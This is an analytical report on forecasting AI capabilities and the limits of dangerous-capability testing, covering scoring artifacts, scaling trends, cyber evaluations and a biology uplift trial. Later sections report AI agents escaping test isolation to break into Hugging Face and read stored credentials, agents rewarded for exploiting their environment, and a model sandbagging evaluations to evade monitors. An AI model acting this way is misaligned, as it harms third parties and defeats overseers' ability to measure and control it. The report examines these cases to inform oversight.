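| Ability | Model | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working, after finetuning | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
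| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last of these, a test called Word in Context, shows how experts can misread a failure. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed the test with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much computing power.

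The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. GPT-3 became able to solve a set of arithmetic problems at about 2 × 10²² training operations, but LaMDA did so only at 10²³. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower such figures, and they mention that other researchers soon got smaller models than Google's to follow instructions. A regulator therefore could not have used a figure from their list as a lasting threshold for an ability.

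One weakness in the evidence for sudden jumps is that each company had trained only a few sizes of model. If two neighboring models differ eightfold in computing power, a steep but steady rise between them looks like a jump. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes this point about sparsely sampled curves.

Wei and colleagues also found that models improved before their scores did. On six tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the correct answer rose with scale while their ordinary scores stayed near chance. The researchers could not use this probability to predict when the scores would rise sharply.

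### Ten correct steps

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps in many emergent abilities came from how the tests were scored. When they replotted results with continuous measures, which give credit for getting closer to the right answer, most of the jumps became smooth curves. They accepted that some real jumps might exist. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes their work.

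Their argument is easiest to see in a task that needs ten correct steps and gives no credit for nine. If the steps are equally hard and independent of each other, then

chance of success = (accuracy on each step)¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily on the individual steps, but someone who saw only the right-hand column would think it had suddenly learned the task somewhere between 80% and 99%. A sudden rise in a score is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

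The ability may still be real. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters for policy may be all-or-nothing. An attack on a computer network, for example, often fails completely if one step fails. For a government, a rise from 11% to 90% is a large change in the danger even if the model improved smoothly throughout.

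Smooth improvement helps forecasters only if they know what the steps are and can predict the accuracy on each. Small errors in those predictions also grow with the length of the task. Suppose a developer expects 97% accuracy per step and gets 99%. On a 10-step task, the forecast success rate is 74% and the actual rate is 90%. On a 50-step task, the forecast is 22% and the actual rate is 61%.

At the low end, a weak ability can look the same as no ability. A model with 50% accuracy per step completes all ten steps once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 91% chance of seeing only failures. Scoring each step separately would reveal the progress, but someone must first break the task into steps. Real steps also differ from those in the formula. A model will do better than the table suggests if it notices its mistakes and tries again, but it will fail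 every time if it cannot do one of the steps.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem to the probability that models assign to wrong options. Suppose a smaller model assigns a probability of 30% to the right answer and 25% to the likeliest wrong one, while a larger model assigns them 40% and 45%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of every wrong option as well as that of the right one.

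### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the scoring explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and evaluated them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

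On eight of the task sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the models' loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. These four were exams in English and Chinese and math word problems in both languages. On the English exam, MMLU, random guessing gives a score of 25%.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures and still found the threshold. They used the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. The Brier score did fall somewhat before the threshold, but that is a weak sign of knowledge, because on a four-option exam a model that knows nothing about the subject averages 1.5 if it picks at random with complete confidence and scores 0.75 if it gives every option 25%.

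If abilities depend on loss, and developers can predict loss, they might be able to predict a model's abilities by first predicting its loss. But Du and colleagues found the 2.2 threshold only by training models whose loss fell below it. Developers can use this result to predict when a known ability will appear in the next model of the same kind, provided the data, tokenizer and architecture stay the same. Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

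A commenter quoted in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a model may gain hundreds or thousands of skills, each abruptly but at different times, so that the many small jumps average out to a smooth loss curve. If so, a smooth curve is no reassurance, because it would look the same whether the next skill was harmless, such as writing sonnets, or dangerous, such as writing exploits.

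Experiments on small models give the idea some support. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports abrupt changes during training that show up on several continuous measures at once. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares copies of a model that differ only in the random numbers used in training. The copies fall into two clusters, those that have an ability and those that lack it, with few in between. The clusters remain under a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token of the correct answer, which the paper uses to rule out an effect of scoring.

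*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows such models through training, with ten runs at each of five sizes of the open Pythia model. Some abilities appear abruptly when the model learns which earlier words to use for the task. Chance affects whether and when this happens, and it is more likely in larger models.

Even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability for an ability like this. A frontier developer usually trains its largest model once, so it sees only one of the possible outcomes. But the largest of these Pythia models has 410 million parameters, less than 1/400 as many as GPT-3, and nobody has shown that chance affects the abilities of frontier models as much.

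The dispute has narrowed since 2023 but is not settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, attributes some of the reported jumps to scoring. It also cites sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal workings that scoring cannot explain. According to the review, it is still unknown which jumps in behavior reflect a real change inside the model. The distinction matters less for regulation than for theory, because a jump caused by scoring is foreseeable only if somebody was already measuring the right steps, and a real jump may not be foreseeable at all.

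### Training a weak model to forecast a strong one

Snell and colleagues found a way to make some predictions before an ability appears. Their method relies on finetuning:

1. Take models that still guess at random on the task when they see only a few examples in a prompt.
2. Finetune copies of them on different amounts of data for that task. With enough examples, some of the copies begin to succeed, and more data lets weaker models succeed.
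3. Fit a curve that relates the number of examples to the loss at which the ability appears.
4. Follow the curve back to the handful of examples in a prompt. The result is a prediction of the loss at which an ordinary model will have the ability without finetuning.

The curve has the form

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are constants that the researchers estimate.

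Researchers tried this on four standard tests where they already knew the point at which the ability appears, using only models that had not yet reached it. Their best estimates of the loss at that point were within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests. In some cases, they could predict the ability in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

A fourfold increase in scale is small compared with the growth between past GPT generations. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. To cover one generation, a developer would have to make more than three fourfold forecasts in succession.

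The finetuning method may be more useful during a training run than before it. Snell and colleagues found that versions of a model saved partway through training worked as well for prediction as separate smaller models. A regulator might require a developer to pause after using a quarter of the planned computing power, finetune the saved model on a list of dangerous tasks, and report what the rest of the run was likely to add. The developer could still abandon the run at that stage. Nobody has published a test of this approach on a frontier model, and the method's success in predicting performance on school exams is only modest evidence that it could predict hacking ability.

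Someone would first have to make the list, with training examples for each item. Forecasting a model's skill at building weapons also requires creating a small model with some of that skill.

### Similar computing power, different abilities

A forecast of what pretraining will produce may still be wrong about the finished model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews the recent evidence. Krajewski and colleagues found in 2025 that, under controlled conditions, accuracy on a task often follows a simple power law in computing power. But models that used similar amounts of computing power can differ widely in ability, because post-training brings out more in some than in others. A 2025 paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho calls scaling laws "unreliable for downstream tasks" in its title. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* cites that paper when it describes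 reliable prediction as still a challenge.

These findings are compatible. A developer that changes only the scale of its own training recipe can predict a good deal about the resulting model. A regulator has to deal with many recipes, and across them the same amount of computing power can produce a range of abilities. The developer can therefore forecast a model's abilities much better than the regulator, which would need those forecasts to make its decisions.

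Extra pretraining can also bring less than a company hoped for, as it did with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after an unusually large pretraining run. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which would have been "a big disaster" for the company. GPT-5, released later that year, used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5.

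### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki's post connects particular values of the loss with particular abilities in a series of frontier models. The values are log-perplexities on OpenAI's own code:

| Log-perplexity | Model | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Make good use of a chain of thought |
| below 0.8 | Later models | Do strong work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
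| about 0.76 | A recent model | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | None yet | Unknown |

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, but it still did not know which model would pass. He says that OpenAI may not be testing for the right abilities at all for the next step.

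The small differences between the values compound, as in the ten-step example, because the probability that a model gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. Over a typical passage of 100 tokens, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as high as a model at 0.91 does. This shows why a small change in average log-perplexity might matter a great deal for long tasks, although the figure does not measure ability, since useful work does not require reproducing a text exactly.

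The relationship between perplexity and intelligence may also change. Pachocki expects that as models approach the lowest possible loss, smaller reductions in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, a forecaster who assumed that each reduction of 0.05 had about the same effect would underestimate the later ones.

It is uncertain how much the lower loss contributed to the new abilities. Mowshowitz asks how much of the correlation comes from everything improving over time, and he reports that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores. Yet GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at attacking software when the British government tested it, while GPT-4.5 had disappointed people even at ordinary coding. If the scores are right, most of that difference came from something other than a lower pretraining loss. Similarly, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,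 but abilities grew considerably.

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurements. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and says OpenAI admits that it has only a little text for the test. The figures support the claim that nobody foresaw the timing more strongly than they support the claim that people should have been watching loss.

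### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

The cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are the most discussed recent case of an ability that a developer says it did not aim for. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company "did not explicitly train" it to have these skills, and attributed them to general improvements.

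Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts. The next model, Mythos Preview, produced 181 working attacks in the same experiment. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Another of their tests gives partial credit, so it bears on the dispute about scoring. They ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels. Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. Mythos Preview also reached the top level, full control of the program, ten times, while the older models never reached it.

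A forecaster who tracked only the top level would have seen results go from zero to ten. The lower levels show a large but much less abrupt improvement. Schaeffer and his co-authors would expect this, although two models are too few to show whether the improvement was smooth. In the Firefox experiment, if an attack took ten equally difficult steps, a success rate of 1% would mean 63% accuracy per step, and 50% would mean 93%. Anthropic has not published figures for the separate steps.

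In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, a blog post from four days after the announcement, Beren (2026) doubts Anthropic's account of where the skill came from and suspects that the company used reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. Beren, who trains language models, argues that a sharp rise in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill. Hacking also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked and there is plenty of free software to practice on. The model's results seem to fit this explanation, with huge gains in hacking, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller gains in most other areas.

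Beren calls this highly speculative and has no inside information, while Carlini and colleagues work for Anthropic and directly contradict it. Anthropic has an interest in how people see the model, and the word "explicitly" in its statement leaves room for general programming exercises that happened to include security problems. Still, its statement is the better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sees the same pattern more widely. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute considers hacking skill increasingly a by-product of general progress.

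If Beren is right, Anthropic chose to train the skill and could hardly have been surprised to get it, and a ban on such training might have delayed it considerably. If Anthropic is right, the company could have expected better coding to bring better hacking, but it had no separate hacking training from which to estimate how much better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the size of the leap, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests.

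### Trends that turned out too slow

Governments often rely on trends when they have no theory of what the next model will do. The best-documented trend in AI hacking ability comes from AISI, which estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its cybersecurity tasks, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes, with a limit on how much text the model could process per task.

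In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the faster trend.

A task length of 16 minutes grows to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months. Before a year had passed, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks the institute rates at eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the longest task the model could manage.

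Such errors would shorten a regulator's warning. In the earlier example, the danger began at 16-hour tasks and safeguards took six months to prepare. A regulator that believed the November figure would have set the alarm at about 9.5 hours. If the February figure was correct, models would have gone from 9.5 to 16 hours in about three and a half months, two and a half months before the safeguards were ready.

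AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, so it would be unfair to call its estimates failed forecasts. The institute says the numbers are uncertain because few tasks are long, experts only estimated the time for many of them, and each trend depends on a small number of models. Leaving out any single model puts the February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so one odd result does not explain the acceleration. The 8-month estimate was right about the direction of progress but wrong about its speed, which is what matters most for a rule that depends on timing.

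In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's combined index of many tests followed a remarkably clear trend over time until Mythos Preview rose above it. He does not find this surprising, because the model was larger than its predecessors. Anthropic knew the model's size before training it, but an outsider who extended the trend by date did not. Some of the unpredictability that outsiders see may therefore come from information the developer has not shared, and a regulator could reduce that part by requiring companies to report their plans.

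### Registered predictions

Much of this evidence comes from looking back at abilities that had already appeared. A threshold or a smooth curve is easy to find afterwards, and nobody knows how many other curves would have predicted something that never happened. A better test is for developers to write down what they expect before a training run and let others compare it with the result.

OpenAI did this for programming problems with GPT-4. In the GPT-4 report, it also promised to register predictions for various abilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. A useful register would cover abilities that matter to regulators, such as breaking out of a hardened browser without human help. For each ability, the developer would name the test and the amount of elicitation, then give two probabilities: that the model will pass at the end of pretraining,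 and that it will pass after post-training.

Companies may object that such a list would help competitors or attackers. Carlini and colleagues faced a similar problem with flaws that nobody had repaired yet. They published a cryptographic hash of each secret document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document, and promised to release the documents later. A developer could commit to its predictions in the same way.

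Anyone could then score the predictions. If a developer gives an ability a probability of 20% and the model turns out to have it, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, so a developer has to average less than that to show any foresight. An outsider who simply extends the existing trend would be harder to beat. One model would give too few results to judge by, but a list of 50 abilities, repeated over several models and companies, would start to show which kinds of ability developers can foresee and how far ahead.

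The score would cover only abilities that somebody had listed. To learn about the others, an independent group would have to record every significant ability that people discovered in the following year and count how many were missing from the list. If few were missing, a targeted pause would look more practical than its critics think, at least where developers can separate the dangerous training from other training. If developers kept missing important abilities, a longer list of forbidden ones would not help much, and a regulator would have to rely on testing or on limits that apply regardless of what the model can do.

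## Whether tests can find a dangerous ability in time

A rule that stops a developer when its model fails a test works only if the test reveals the danger before the model does harm. In August 2026 OpenAI got a warning about Astra from its tests several weeks before the release. But a month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during another test.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

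Testers begin with a harm they want to prevent, such as an attack on a company's network, and build a task that imitates the work involved. They give the model tools and a budget, let it try several times, and score how far it gets. They often switch off the safeguards that make a released model refuse such requests, to see the most it could do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and tries to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. The model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

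Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Counting only finished attacks would have given little warning that models were getting better at cyber attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and the best single attempt stopped at 22 steps, short of a finished attack. But the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6.

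### How much a failure proves

A model that can do something some of the time may fail every attempt in a short test. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance of missing the ability = (1 − success rate)^(number of attempts).

For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did, the chance is 0.7³, or 34%, with three attempts and 0.7¹⁰, or 3%, with ten. Rarer successes are much easier to miss:

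| True success rate | Chance of no success in 3 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 3% | almost zero |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 61% |

By the same formula, a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. A tester who sees ten failures and wants 95% confidence can therefore conclude only that the rate is below about 26%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take 299 failures in a row.

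Whether a 1% success rate is dangerous depends on the target. An attacker who can try a hundred times without consequences has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. On a well-defended network, the first few failures might set off an alarm.

Extra attempts are fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt limited to 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At the average price, 299 attempts at one task would cost about $3,000. Doing the same for 71 tasks would cost about $212,000, which a company that trains frontier models can afford. Newer models and longer tasks may cost more, but too few attempts is still probably the easiest weakness of these tests to fix.

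### How hard the testers try

More attempts are no use if testers give the model too little help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers should find the score a model could reach with about as much extra effort as a motivated bad actor would put in. But there is always another way to improve a score, so testers have no clear point at which to stop, and the paper leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

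The effect of the computing budget is the best measured. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million would presumably have seen Mythos Preview fail no matter how many attempts it made.

The gain from a larger budget varies greatly between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the budgets on five public tests above the levels that testers typically use. The table shows the average gains for six models:

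| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

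HealthBench uses its own point scale, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

Budget still matters on the two software tests, despite the small gains there. Testers already use large budgets for these tests, and AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. A tester who sets a low limit to save money could miss that improvement.

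Models seem to keep getting better at hacking as their token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues had results for ten models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. In AISI's earlier study, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, as when it tries an attack and sees whether it succeeds. HealthBench offers little such feedback.

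AISI estimates the length of task that the most capable recent models complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. A regulator who seemed to have a comfortable margin under the lower limit could have almost none.

In the earlier example, task length doubled every four months, the alarm sounded at 5.7 hours, and the danger began at 16 hours. A regulator using the smaller budget would measure a task length of 2 hours and expect the alarm in six months and the danger in twelve. With the larger budget, it would measure 14 hours and expect the danger in about three weeks. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI's longest task in this set takes an expert 12 hours.

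The error also grows as models improve, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. Over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A regulator who kept the same low limit every year to compare models fairly would underestimate both how capable they were and how fast they were improving.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. More directly, they may sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than they can. OpenAI reports that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without detection. Astra was acting under instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. Still, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if anyone, including the developer, has a reason to want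 a low score. One way to check is to train the model further on the tested task, which may bring out an ability it has been hiding.

### Gains after the test

A test result applies to the model as it was that day, and the developer may continue to train it. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, in which the model attacks an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck at an earlier stage, in an ordinary computer network. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

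The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3. That difference alone could be luck, because if the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would have had at least six of them about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that later versions of one model can change AISI's estimate of what frontier models can do, even without a new release. A regulator that approved "Mythos Preview" by name would have approved a model whose abilities were still changing.

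A model can also become more dangerous without further training if computing power gets cheaper. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount to a model's success rate. It gives a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling. An attacker with a fixed amount of money would gain about five points each time the price of tokens halved.

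Better tools and fine-tuning by users may later make a model more capable, so some developers leave a margin, called a safety buffer, for these improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% for its explanation of how it accounts for them. The developer had said it might test more often, or lower its alert level, if progress made the buffer too small. The reviewers wanted to know which improvements it had tried and what forecasts it had used to set the buffer.

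Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether a buffer is large enough. A regulator could ask for regular retests, using the best tools and the largest practical budget at the time. Once a developer has published the weights, though, a retest can only show what people now have to defend against.

### Tests that have become too easy

Testers also need tasks harder than the ones the model can already do. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens for its published trend partly because recent models succeed so often without the limit that AISI cannot calculate a task length. The low limit keeps the test usable, but the results understate what the models can do.

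METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete across a broader range of software work, and has reached a similar ceiling. It said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

When a model reaches a test's ceiling, the test can still show that the model has passed a lower level, but it cannot rule out that the model has passed a higher one. In the 16-hour example, METR's tasks might be adequate for an alarm at 5.7 hours, but a regulator that set its limit at 40 hours could not reliably tell whether a model had crossed it.

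Building harder tasks is slow and expensive because human experts must first do the tasks, or at least estimate how long they would take. Longer tasks also require more computing power to run. According to AISI, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. One attempt at a week-long task could therefore use more than ten times the token budget for The Last Ones.

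AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations, which would make them harder and more realistic. It is also trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. If this works, testers could examine more models and repeat the tests more often. But the predictions would have to hold for abilities that appear only at the largest budgets, which cheaper tests miss.

### When a high score overstates the danger

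Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The simulated network in The Last Ones has no defenders, and the test does not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms on a real network. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Frontier models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of how to fix failed experiments, which suggests that they might help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little experience of lab work. One randomly assigned group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

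Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and practiced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without it, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results, and their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

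This may be partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to convey in writing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants were also not good at getting help from the AI. Of those who had access to it, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and many struggled to get correct DNA sequences from it. Unlike a written test by experts, which measures what the model knows, the trial measured what beginners could get out of the model.

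A regulator who had stopped these models because of their scores on written tests might have acted too early. But the trial is weak evidence that the models were safe, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved since mid-2025, and a trained biologist could probably use them better than these participants did.

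The trial also took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. A regulator can use such trials to learn how scores on written tests relate to real danger, but it cannot wait for one before every release.

### How testing worked for Astra

OpenAI's tests of Astra gave the company useful information in time to act on it. On 7 August, almost four weeks before the release, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra later became the first model that OpenAI placed at that level.

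Several kinds of test supported the rating. Besides the automatic tests and the attack on a browser, experts had Astra examine a hardened operating system. Astra found several flaws and combined them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Poor elicitation or too few attempts can make a test miss an ability, but they could not have produced a success like this.

OpenAI also acted before it had proof, increasing its testing of safeguards and pausing some internal work once it could no longer rule out the danger. A regulator could adopt the same standard by requiring developers to rule out the danger before they continue. Ten failed attacks would not meet that standard, because they are compatible with a success rate of 26%, but they might be enough to let a model through under a rule that required proof of danger.

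Because of the rating, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past this layer of protection, although OpenAI has others. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

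This account comes mainly from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that its process worked. Hacking was also a relatively easy danger to test for, because it was already on OpenAI's list and testers can see at once whether an attack succeeds. Astra's case therefore provides little evidence of how well the company would detect a danger that nobody had listed, or one that takes months to become apparent, as in the biology trial.

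### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July evaluation, OpenAI was testing how well models with reduced safeguards could attack software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said in its first account that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR, which later investigated, thought the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test was scored.

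Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Hugging Face's security team detected the activity on its systems and stopped it.

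A check before release would not have prevented this harm. The model that did most of the work was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had evaluated the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated it High rather than Critical. The harm came from how the agents behaved during an evaluation, and a rating of their ability would not have predicted whether they would stay inside the test.

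OpenAI believes that its customer safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the models were more dangerous in the test than in ordinary use. To elicit a model's abilities well, testers have to remove safeguards and give it a large budget, so the tests that are best at finding an ability also need the strongest isolation. Testers could reduce the risk by starting with small budgets and checking the isolation before each increase, but this would take longer.

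About a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using the internet without permission. After the alert, the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, and the break-in followed about two weeks later. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company had evidence in time but no rule requiring anyone to act on it.

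The behavior may have begun even earlier, in training. OpenAI found that agents in one training run increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools did not work. Some received rewards for completing a task this way, including one that copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate. An evaluator with access to the training records could see such rewards, but a regulator that inspected only finished models would not.

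Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The OpenAI incident also makes it less reassuring that AISI's tests were simulations. OpenAI took it as a sign that the abilities AISI had measured apply to real systems too. Hugging Face had defenders, but they stopped the attack only after the agents had got in.

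OpenAI paused part of its work afterwards and added a check on a model's behavior before internal use. A check then would cover research prototypes as well as products. It would still come after training, and someone would have to run it in an environment the model could not escape.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A regulator would need to know how often tests miss a dangerous ability. It could find out by having independent testers retest every frontier model six and twelve months after its first evaluation, with the best tools and a much larger budget. The testers would count the abilities that were above a danger threshold by then and that the first evaluation had not found. They would separate abilities the original model already had from those that came from later training, because the first kind shows that the testing was poor and the second shows that the safety buffer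 was too small.

There are few frontier models, so this would take years. Blind trials could produce results sooner. A developer could train some copies of a model to have a particular skill and hide it, leave other copies without the skill, and ask outside testers to tell them apart. The testers would not know how many copies had the skill, and they would have the same time and budget as in a real evaluation. Most of these trials could use a harmless skill.

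For biology, someone would have to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more people. If about 6.6% of those without AI succeed, as in the first trial, a standard calculation suggests that each group would need roughly 300 people, about four times as many as before, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

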